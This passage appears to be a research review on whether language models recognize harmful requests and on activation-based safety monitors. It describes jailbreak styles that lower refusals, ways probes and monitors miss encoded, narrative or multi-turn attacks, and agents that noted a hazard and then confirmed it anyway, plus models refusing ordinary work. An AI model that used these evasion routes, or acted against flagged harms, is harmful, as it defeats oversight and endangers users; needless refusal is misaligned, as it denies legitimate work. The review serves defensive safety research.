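### Training the decision to come first

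If reasoning can undo a refusal, one response is to train the model to decide before it reasons. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that three distilled DeepSeek models resisted adversarial prompts much better with reasoning switched off. Their method, PreSafe, trains a reasoning model to make a similar decision from the prompt alone.

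They first recorded which requests a safer model refused, such as the same model without reasoning, and trained a small classifier to predict those refusals. Its predictions then served as targets for the reasoning model. During training, a temporary linear layer averaged the final-layer activations over the $n$ prompt tokens and computed a refusal probability:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i + b\right).$$

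The total loss added the error of this prediction to an ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{align}}.$$

The first term taught the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about benign ones. The second encouraged it to encode the decision in its activations before reasoning began. The researchers discarded the temporary layer after training.

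After training, six models gave harmful answers to 3 to 7 percent of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 26 to 67 percent before. On harder adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the rate was 14 to 25 percent, compared with 51 to 64 percent before. The models refused 7 to 14 percent of everyday Alpaca requests, compared with 4 to 17 percent before, though the refusal rate rose in four of the six. Scores on reasoning benchmarks remained similar in the two models tested.

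An ablation in the distilled Qwen model separated the two parts of the loss:

| Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning and early decision signal | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for about 90 percent of the improvement on plain harmful requests, but only about a quarter of the improvement on adversarial ones. The early decision signal therefore mattered more on adversarial requests, where the harm was harder to recognize.

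These results imply that the prompt usually contains enough information for a model to decide before it reasons, and that training can teach it to do so. They do not show that reasoning models normally decide this early. They also do not show that an early decision would stay the same if the model then read contrary reasoning, because Chen and colleagues trained the model to refuse without writing any reasoning. Repeating the GPT-OSS test on these models would show whether supplied reasoning could still reverse the decision.

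### What a monitor has to record

A monitor that reads a refusal signal at the prompt is making a forecast, and each later reversal makes the forecast worse. Suppose the signal shows perfectly which way the model is leaning, half of the requests lean each way, and reasoning reverses a fraction $f$ of both kinds. The correlation between the early signal and the outcome is then

$$\rho = (1-f)-f = 1-2f.$$

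The correlation between the early signal and the final decision is 1 if reasoning reverses no decisions, 0.8 if it reverses one in ten, and 0 if it reverses half. Reversals do not make a harmfulness reading less accurate in this way, because a request to embezzle money remains harmful whatever the model later writes. Readings taken at the prompt can therefore be useful for checking whether the model recognizes a harmful request, even when they are poor predictors of refusal.

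To follow the decision, a monitor needs readings at the end of the prompt, at intervals during the reasoning, at the tokens that end the reasoning, and in the answer. A single average over the reasoning would hide the late drop that Yin and colleagues observed. For example, if a score stays at 0.9 for 490 tokens and falls to 0.1 for the last ten, the average is still 0.88. The answer needs its own readings because information about harm can reappear there.

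The monitor should also keep the text alongside the activations. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model listed ways to break into an email account in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. A record of the answer alone would leave out the harmful content. The record should also mark any reasoning that someone else inserted, as in the GPT-OSS test, because a change that follows inserted text is weaker evidence that the model reconsidered on its own.

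## Do recognition and action also separate in tool use and in requests that are not harmful?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from chat models responding to harmful requests in text. If the gap between recognition and action appeared only there, it could be a by-product of safety training, which mostly teaches refusal in conversation. A more general gap should also appear when a model acts through software, and when it has to recognize an impossible question or an ordinary instruction rather than a harmful request. Some of the relevant experiments read the model's activations. Others only compare its answers with its actions, which is weaker evidence of what happens inside it.

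### Harmful requests carried out through tools

Many models can call tools, which are functions that send an email, query a database or change a file. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with the tools needed to carry it out.

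The researchers changed the setting in steps. They first added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, then showed the model the functions but asked for an answer in prose, and finally told it to make the call. These are the refusal rates for four of the models:

| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
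| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often in the tool-call setting than in conversation, with refusal rates falling by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone had no consistent effect, but making the tools visible accounted for 35 to 88 percent of the total drop. Part of that effect came from conflicting instructions, because the agent prompt told the model to make tool calls while a later line asked for prose. Without the instruction to make calls, visible tools still accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the drop. Scoring differences could also explain some of the overall drop, since the researchers checked for the relevant function call in the tool-call setting but used a language model to judge responses in conversation.

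They then tested whether the models still represented the harm. In each setting, they computed a harm direction from harmful and benign requests, at the position just before the reply. They evaluated it by AUROC, which measures how reliably harmful requests score above benign ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The conversational direction reached 0.758 to 0.913 on tool requests, and the tool direction reached 0.732 to 0.941 on conversational ones. Much of the information about harm was therefore still present and carried over between settings.

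The harm direction may only reflect whether the model is about to refuse. At this position, the harm and refusal directions were far more similar than those Zhao and colleagues took from two different positions. Where Rodríguez and colleagues could estimate both directions, the similarity between them was 76 to 97 percent of the highest value that noise allowed.

Llama 3.1 8B provides a check, because it refused so few tool requests. Suppose a signal recorded only the outcome, and the model refused a fraction $r$ of harmful requests and no benign ones. The signal would rank every refused request above the benign ones and could only guess about the rest, which gives

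$$\mathrm{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.096$, that is about 0.55. The measured values on Llama's tool requests were 0.81 with the conversational direction and 0.89 with the tool direction. The activations therefore contain information beyond the outcome, although a tendency toward refusal too weak to cause a refusal could explain some of the difference.

AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount. It therefore can't show whether the harm signal is still strong enough to trigger a refusal. To check this, Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the refusal rate against the projection onto the harm direction. At similar projections, models refused less often with tools than without them. The gap was especially large at low projections, reaching 43 to 98 percentage points in the lowest third of requests.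 The researchers conclude that a request has to register as more harmful before a model with tools refuses it.

This comparison assumes that a given projection means the same thing in both settings, which is doubtful. Harm directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, while repeated estimates within a setting had a similarity of 0.94 or higher. The tool text also moved activations along the harm direction, though no more than along random directions, and any such movement would change the apparent threshold. The drop in refusals is well supported, but the size of the threshold shift is uncertain.

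Models also seem to build the harm signal from partly different components in the two settings. In seven models, the researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to the signal in each setting relative to the other, and replaced their activity with its average on benign requests. In each setting, the harm signal weakened more when they replaced that setting's neurons than when they replaced the other's. The same experiment on attention heads gave no consistent result.

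### Agents that flag a harm and confirm it anyway

Behavioral studies can include proprietary models, even though outside researchers cannot read their activations. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks for agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots and clicking. In one task, the user asks the agent to handle a colleague's email about booking a spa session for a client. One page shows that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. The instruction and each page are harmless by themselves, but booking the session would be unsafe for the client.

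Every task had a harmless version that differed in one fact, such as a water temperature of 32 °C. An agent that avoids the harmful booking but completes the harmless one has probably noticed the danger, while an agent that completes neither may just be failing at the task. In another version, the user stated the hazard in one sentence. Server logs recorded what the agent confirmed, so the main results did not rely on a language model's judgment.

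Ten configurations of general-purpose models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, carried out the harm in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs. When the user stated the hazard, they did so in 1.1 to 22.0 percent. They completed 91.8 to 99.6 percent of the benign twins. Five configurations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs. However, three of these five completed only 24.2 to 65.5 percent of the benign twins, so part of their safety came from not acting.

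To test recognition, Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek models the pages of each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With written reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of their benign twins. When acting as agents, they still carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harms, even though they had answered "stop" for 81 to 89 percent of the ones they carried out. Without written reasoning, they told harmful tasks from benign ones much less reliably, answering "stop" for 62 to 73 percent of harmful tasks and 38 to 44 percent of the twins.

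However, the model had all the pages when it answered the question, but when it acted, it had its earlier replies and only the two previous screenshots. Because it could read page text only in screenshots, a fact from an early email could be gone by the time it confirmed the booking, unless it had written that fact into a reply. Missing information may therefore explain part of the gap between the model's judgment and its action.

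In an experiment that supports this, Zhou and colleagues paused one DeepSeek model on the final review page and asked whether it should carry out the action as it stood. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 points when the model did not write out its reasoning and 11.5 points when it did. The effect depended on where the fact about the person appeared. When it was on the booking site, harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. The model answered "stop" in 29 to 45 percent of those harmful tasks, compared with only 2 to 14 percent when the fact had appeared in an earlier email.

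Memory may not explain every case. A later DeepSeek build confirmed the harmful action in about 15 percent of runs, and in 81 to 87 percent of those it had already stated the conflict in its reasoning. One agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the scan. But agents did not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, so an agent that identified a conflict several steps before the end could still have lost it.

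The weakness also extends beyond safety. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced safety limits with budget limits of the same form, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the budget limit appeared only on screen, the DeepSeek agent broke it in 100 percent of runs without written reasoning and 92.6 percent with written reasoning. It broke the matching safety limits less often, in 82.3 and 52.6 percent of runs respectively. Agents seem to use facts from earlier screens poorly in general, but somewhat better when safety is at stake.

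In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also scored understanding separately from refusal in ten models acting as assistants for wearable cameras. The models received first-person video and a spoken harmful request. A model counted as understanding the request if it identified what the user intended and scored at least 3 out of 5 for saying who could be harmed, how, and with what result. Han and colleagues report that models often recognized a harm and helped anyway. In the test with spoken replies, a Gemini model responded unsafely to 46.2 percent of requests and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to 86.9 percent.

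In both behavioral studies, the researchers asked the model directly about harm. Its answers show that it can identify the harm when prompted to look for it, but it may not have done so while carrying out the task. For open-weight agents, measuring activations along a harmfulness direction as the model acts, like the one Zhao and colleagues used in chat, could help settle whether it recognizes the harm at that moment.

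### Questions with no valid answer

Models also sometimes answer harmless questions that have no valid answer. For example, they may say that the cotangent of −540° is 0, when it is undefined. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether models fail to recognize the problem in such questions or recognize it and answer anyway. They gave 11 chat models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, pairs of math and code questions in which one version had an answer and the other broke a formal rule, for instance by dividing by zero.

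To find a signal for impossibility, they first removed the main ways in which answerable questions vary, such as topic and format. If the columns of $U$ are the 100 largest of these directions of variation, the impossibility direction is the difference in means of what remains:

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - UU^\top\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{imp}} \propto \overline{R}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \overline{R}_{\text{answerable}}.$$

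Before the model wrote anything, this direction separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.907 without the removal step.

The impossibility direction was nearly perpendicular to the standard safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087. That is hardly surprising, since harmful requests and impossible sums have little in common. Du and Hu therefore also computed a direction for the matching behavior. Using only unanswerable questions, they subtracted the mean for those the model answered anyway from the mean for those where it pointed out the problem. The averages over the six combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison were:

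| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Impossibility and pointing out the problem | 0.40 |
| Impossibility and safety refusal | 0.13 |
| Pointing out the problem and safety refusal | 0.08 |

The low similarity to safety refusal depends partly on the removal step. Without it, the cosine between impossibility and safety refusal averaged 0.240 across all models and reached 0.781 in one case. Du and Hu attribute most of this to shared variation in topic, format and sentence structure.

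They conclude that the models have the information but fail to use it to object. The cosine of 0.40 suggests this is only part of the explanation. The behavior direction points from questions the model answered anyway to questions where it objected, so a positive cosine means the impossibility signal was on average weaker for the questions it answered. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from weaker recognition.

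Steering shows that the impossibility signal can affect behavior. In Mistral 7B, adding the signal's direction made the model object to valid questions, and subtracting it made the model answer invalid ones. For both math and code, these effects were 33 to 44 points larger than those of a random direction. Other models responded less consistently, and in Qwen3-14B neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked on math. The scores also depend largely on labels from a language model, and a person checked only some of those labels.

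The steered models almost never used phrases such as "I cannot". Instead, they pointed out the mistake in the question, so a search for stock refusal phrases would miss these responses. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that Gemma has different directions for safety refusals and for requests it cannot answer.

The impossibility signal was also present in six base models, before chat training. It identified unanswerable math questions with an average AUROC of about 0.98, and its similarity to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests was already low. Chat training therefore didn't create this separation, and it did little to reduce it.

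### How a model represents an ordinary instruction

For most instructions, the right response is to comply, so a model has to represent what it should do rather than a reason to object. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using pairs of tasks that differ only in the instruction. For example, one instruction asks for the comparative form of an adjective, and the other asks for the antonym of the same adjective.

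Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied activations from the last token of the instruction into a run that contained the adjective but had a filler token instead of the instruction. The answer to the missing instruction then moved up in the model's ranking of possible next words. The model had therefore formed a usable summary of the instruction, which the researchers call an instruction vector, before it read the adjective.

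Copying activations from two layers together often had a larger effect than the two separate effects added up. If $E(i)$ is the effect of copying layer $i$, then

$$E(i,j) > E(i)+E(j).$$

Patching one layer at a time can therefore underestimate how much a model uses a piece of information. The same applies to patching studies of refusal, where a small effect at one layer may only mean that the model combines the information there with information at another layer.

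A linear probe identified the task from rephrased instructions with more than 98 percent accuracy in both base and chat models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that instruction tuning teaches a model to use the vector to select which components process the query. Their evidence is that different instructions activated nearly the same attention heads in early layers but different ones in later layers. This evidence is less certain than the patching result because they could run the analysis only on the 1-billion-parameter models and followed only the strongest attention links.

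These experiments show that a model can tell one instruction from another. To test whether it can also tell an instruction from other text, researchers need to compare the instruction with similar words that are not an instruction. Lindsey (2026) made such a comparison with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked a model to copy a sentence and told it either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while doing so. He then measured how closely the activations over the copied sentence matched a vector for that word.

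Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, the difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt only said that its writer often, or didn't often, think about aquariums, so the word and the negation alone can't explain the effect. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction, so the effect also doesn't depend on phrasing the request as a command.

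Most models told not to think about aquariums still represented the word more strongly than the baseline. This is weak evidence of disobedience. Lindsey's baseline came from unrelated words, so the excess may be due to the model having read "aquariums" in the prompt. A model also has to represent the word in some form to process an instruction to avoid it.

In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation of the word fell to the baseline by the final layer, but in the Claude 3 models it remained. Because the final layer determines the next word, Lindsey suggests that the older models had something like an impulse to say the word, while the newer ones represented it silently. Measuring only the final layer would have missed the representation in the newer models.

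### Registering an instruction, judging it harmful and being able to follow it

A model can register that some text is an instruction to it, classify what the text asks for as harmful, and be able to do what it asks. These can occur in different combinations:

| Text | Instruction to the model? | Harmful if carried out? | Can the model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for the antonym of an adjective | Yes | No | Usually |
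| A request for help with embezzlement | Yes | Yes | Often |
| A request for the cotangent of −540° | Yes | No | No |
| A novel in which one character orders another to burn down a house | No | Yes | No |

Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones tests only the harm column. Testing the other columns requires different comparisons, because one cannot tell which column explains a model's failure to comply from the failure alone.

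In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) separated ability from compliance by giving models contradictory but harmless instructions. The system prompt might ask for a reply in JSON, a structured data format, while the user asked for plain prose. Eight models were able to follow such instructions, doing so at least 94 percent of the time without a conflict. When the instructions conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of trials.

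Just before Llama's reply, a probe could predict which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for the two outcomes) of 97 percent. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style and placement of the instructions reached 80 percent, so the activations added information. But as Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that produces both outcomes must differ internally between them. The probe's ability to detect the coming outcome therefore doesn't show that the model recognized the instruction it didn't follow.

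Steering gave better evidence that the model can use an instruction it would otherwise not follow. On four conflicts, a direction averaged from four separate probes raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 percent. To comply, the model needed access to the system prompt's instruction, unless the steering happened to favor the requested format. To rule this out, the researchers tested each conflict with the instructions in both positions. Compliance exceeded 65 percent in six of the eight combinations but stayed near zero in the other two, including one of the two JSON cases. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance to only 15.6 percent.

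Activations also carry some information about whether a model will succeed in following an instruction. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict this before the reply began. The probes' AUROC was about 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks but close to chance on new types of instruction. The direction they found was related more to how the prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction was. A general sense of ability should have carried over to new types of instruction, so the models "know" this only in a much narrower sense than the title suggests.

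*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes similar probes at the post-instruction tokens, trained to predict whether a model will solve a problem. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76. The researchers suggest that reasoning leaves the signal in a form that a linear probe can't fully capture. Success may also be harder to predict because it depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Such a probe could be detecting how hard a problem is for any model. Testing it on problems that one model solves and another doesn't would show whether it detects the model's own ability.

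## How reliable are monitors that read recognition from activations?

If models recognize harm in some of the requests they accept, a monitor that reads their activations could flag harmful requests that the models don't refuse. It would need little extra computation, since the model produces the activations anyway. But the monitor has to work on requests unlike those used to build it, without raising too many false alarms. Even an accurate monitor may be detecting topic, wording or format instead of the model's recognition of harm, because activations carry information about those too.

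### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard from their harmfulness score. It uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to compute the average, or center, of each group in each layer. It classifies a new request as harmful if the score is above zero, meaning that, averaged across layers, the request is closer to the harmful center than to the harmless one. The result is available before the model starts its reply.

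Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. For each chat model, they tested both monitors on requests that the model had mishandled, so the test requests differ between models. The table gives the percentage of requests that each monitor classified correctly.

| Requests | Llama 2: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 2: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard |
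|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with added strings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Harmful, reworded to persuade | 0.0 | 41.6 | 6.8 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 75.0 |
| Harmful, in a scenario template | 76.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 53.5 |
| Plain harmful, accepted | 45.5 | 93.9 | 37.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 54.6 |
| Harmless, refused | 84.4 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and equally well in one. It trailed by the most on scenario templates in Qwen2, where it detected 53.5 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 91.4 percent for Llama Guard 3.

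Latent Guard had an advantage in two of the tests. The accepted harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, and Zhao and colleagues had built the harmful center partly from refused SORRY-Bench requests because this improved the results. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and the pool for the harmless center included XSTest prompts that the model had answered. The test requests were new, but Latent Guard's centers already reflected the style of both collections.

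It did much worse on unfamiliar collections. ToxicChat contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and results on it include both harmful and harmless text:

| Monitor | Harmful text flagged | Harmless text flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.2% | 7.4% | 39.8 points |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 31.7% | 16.5% | 15.2 points |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 34.0% | 19.9% | 14.1 points |
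| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 72.7% | 64.7% | 8.0 points |

A monitor that flagged text at random would have a difference of zero. The Llama 2 version flagged more of the harmful text than any other version, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the harmless text, so it was the worst at telling the two apart.

A second test of Latent Guard used eight categories of harmful text from an OpenAI moderation dataset. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught 20 to 53 percent of the text, depending on the category, while the Llama 2 version caught 80 to 94 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Latent Guard generalizes better in Llama 2 because that model represents different kinds of harm more similarly. But the reported results cover only harmful text, so a monitor that flags most unfamiliar text would also score well.

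Adding a small number of harmful examples from the tested category, such as 50, raised the scores of the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions to between 83 and 96 percent. The same doubt applies here, because the texts in this dataset are mostly not clear instructions. The added examples may have taught Latent Guard to recognize the harm, or they may have moved the harmful center toward any text written in that style. Testing harmless text from the same source would have shown which. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the failures on unfamiliar data as a limitation, and note that Llama Guard 3 was trained on a much larger and more varied dataset.

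### After fine-tuning for compliance

An activation-based monitor also has to keep working when further training changes the model. Zhao and colleagues trained chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to accept new harmful requests, but those requests' harmfulness scores hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them. The researchers claim this robustness only for the narrow kind of fine-tuning they tested.

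The refusal signal also remained stable after fine-tuning, which makes it less useful for predicting what the model will do. Zhao and colleagues measured it at the last post-instruction token by taking the mean activation for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted and subtracting the mean for accepted harmless requests. Adding the resulting direction still produced high refusal rates on harmless requests, nearly as high as the original refusal direction had, and the effect weakened only slightly as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. The model had accepted both the harmful and the harmless requests used to compute the direction, so a signal that reflected only its decision should not have differed between them.

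One explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place but changes how it affects later steps. Another is that the direction largely reflects harmfulness, which still differed between the groups and can also cause refusals when amplified. Either way, a monitor that treated this signal as the model's decision could report a refusal just before the model complied. Anyone using the signal to predict behavior would have to check it against the model's replies again after each round of training.

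### What a probe learns from its training data

Latent Guard has some trouble with unfamiliar text, but the trained probes in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had much more. The researchers studied seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a probe on the final-layer activation at the last token, using Alpaca for harmless prompts and one of two collections for harmful ones. They then tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same collections and on three new datasets.

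| Test data | Accuracy across models and training sets |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4–43.4% |

The paper's text gives the drops as 15 to 99 percentage points, but the individual results range from 4 to 21 points on the new harmless prompts and from 56 to 99 points on the new harmful ones. The problem persisted in larger models. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe with 99.4 percent accuracy on familiar data classified every HarmBench request as harmless.

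Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so a result near zero means the probe relied on a feature that almost always led to the wrong answer. A likely candidate is whether the request is phrased as a question or a command. One of the harmful training collections is called ForbiddenQuestions, while Alpaca and AdvBench both consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do very well on its training collections and then classify harmful commands as harmless.

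Wang and colleagues ran several controls for surface patterns like this. They first trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without access to the model's activations. Its accuracy on the familiar data was 84 to 100 percent, and usually above 95. A probe's high accuracy on these collections is therefore no evidence that it detects harm, although the result does not show which features the probe uses.

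Next, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had classified 98.6 to 100 percent of the original requests correctly, but they classified only 8 to 37 percent of the harmless versions correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe XSTest prompts, so alarming words influenced them too.

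The replacement test is harder to interpret than it seems because some of the supposedly harmless prompts may have read like misspelled harmful ones, and a model might reasonably represent them as such. The instructions asked GPT-4o for words that looked or sounded like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. The rephrasing test used only harmless content, so the probes may have recovered because they class most text in an unfamiliar format as harmless, as they did on AdvBench and HarmBench.

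The choice of layer made little difference. Probes on the first layer reached 94 to 98 percent on familiar data and failed on AdvBench about as badly as probes on later layers. Results were similar for base and chat models.

The models may still be able to recognize harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the harmful prompts and at least 99.8 percent of the harmless ones. The models had no chance to learn the quirks of those datasets for this task, so these results are better evidence of recognition than the probe's accuracy. But word counts could also separate similar sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and testing the models on the altered prompts that fooled the probes would have been more informative.

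These failures apply most directly to probes trained on one harmless and one harmful collection. Broader training data might prevent some of them.

### A probe that recognized individual requests

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) withdrew one of their own results in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* because of a subtler error. They studied requests encoded by swapping many letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones on the same topics. When the requests were encoded and placed in a template announcing the encoding, it refused 99 percent of each. Putting the template around plain text raised refusals of harmless requests to 83 percent, which means much of the change was a reaction to format.

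Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses everything still recognizes which requests are harmful. They fitted a harm direction to activations from the plain requests and applied it to the encoded ones. This direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models they tested. This seemed to show that the models still recognized harm, but that their refusals no longer depended on it.

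However, the encoded requests were versions of the same 200 requests that the researchers had used to fit the direction. If a model can decode the text, the activation for an encoded request lies close to the one for its plain version. A probe that has memorized the labels of the 200 plain requests can then label the encoded versions correctly without having learned anything about harm.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the direction on encoded versions of requests left out of the fitting, its AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, lower than the same models' results on new plain-text requests. With training sets of equal size, having seen a request in plain text raised the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.38. Length is also a concern because the harmful requests were somewhat longer. Character count alone gave an AUROC of 0.654, which is higher than the lowest result of 0.618 on the left-out requests.

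Two earlier checks had missed the error. A permutation test, which shuffles labels to estimate what scores chance could produce, did not show what the probe was detecting. The researchers had also compared the probe's results with its results on encodings that the models could not decode. This comparison set too low a standard. When a model cannot decode a request, its internal representation of the encoded version does not resemble that of the plain version, so the probe could not identify individual requests. In a related test, 14 of 15 encodings passed the permutation test, but only two beat the standard set by undecodable text.

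The corrected scores suggest that encoding degrades the representation of harm, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this. They used only 100 requests of each kind and did not intervene on the activations. The same error can occur in any study that fits a probe to one version of a set of requests and tests it on another, such as a translation, paraphrase or role-play.

### How many alarms are correct?

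Even a monitor that generalizes well can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are usually rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction $d$ of the harmful ones and $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

In Llama 3, Latent Guard flagged 59.3 percent of the accepted harmful requests and 21.5 percent of the refused harmless ones. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the monitor would flag about 59 of the harmful requests and about 2,129 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 2.7 percent of the flagged requests would be harmful.

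Both test sets are deliberately hard, containing only requests that the model had already mishandled, with the harmless ones drawn from prompts designed to look dangerous. Most ordinary requests look nothing like these, so the calculation does not predict how Latent Guard would perform in use. ToxicChat is closer to ordinary traffic, but the results there for Llama 3 are no more encouraging. Latent Guard detects 31.7 percent of harmful requests and flags 16.5 percent of harmless ones, so at the same base rate 1.9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

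The false-alarm rate matters most here. Increasing detection from 59.3 to 100 percent in the first example would raise the share of correct alarms to only 4.5 percent. For half the alarms to be correct without better detection, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 0.6 percent of harmless requests. Raising the cutoff above zero would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more harmful requests.

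### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies that use activation probes have designed them around this problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The researchers chose each probe's cutoff using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary harmless prompts counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

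The tests used several kinds of prompt that differed from the training data, including very long ones that combined a request with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares a basic linear probe with the probe selected for further experiments and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts from their text.

| Error | Basic linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
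|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The basic probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages its score over all tokens. A harmful 100-token passage is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects the average. Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this but causes false alarms. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless prompt of that length would trigger an alarm 59 percent of the time. One probe that used maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of long harmless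 prompts.

The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short harmful passage can still stand out while a single odd token has less influence. This fixed the problem with long prompts, even though Kramár and colleagues had trained the probe only on short ones. It helped much less against attacks spread over several turns or rewritten as narratives. Deliberate evasion remains an unsolved problem for these monitors.

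At the selected probe's error rates on short prompts, 57 percent of its alarms would be correct if 1 prompt in 100 were an attack, but only 1.3 percent would be correct if 1 in 10,000 were. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8 percent of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than using either alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates was large.

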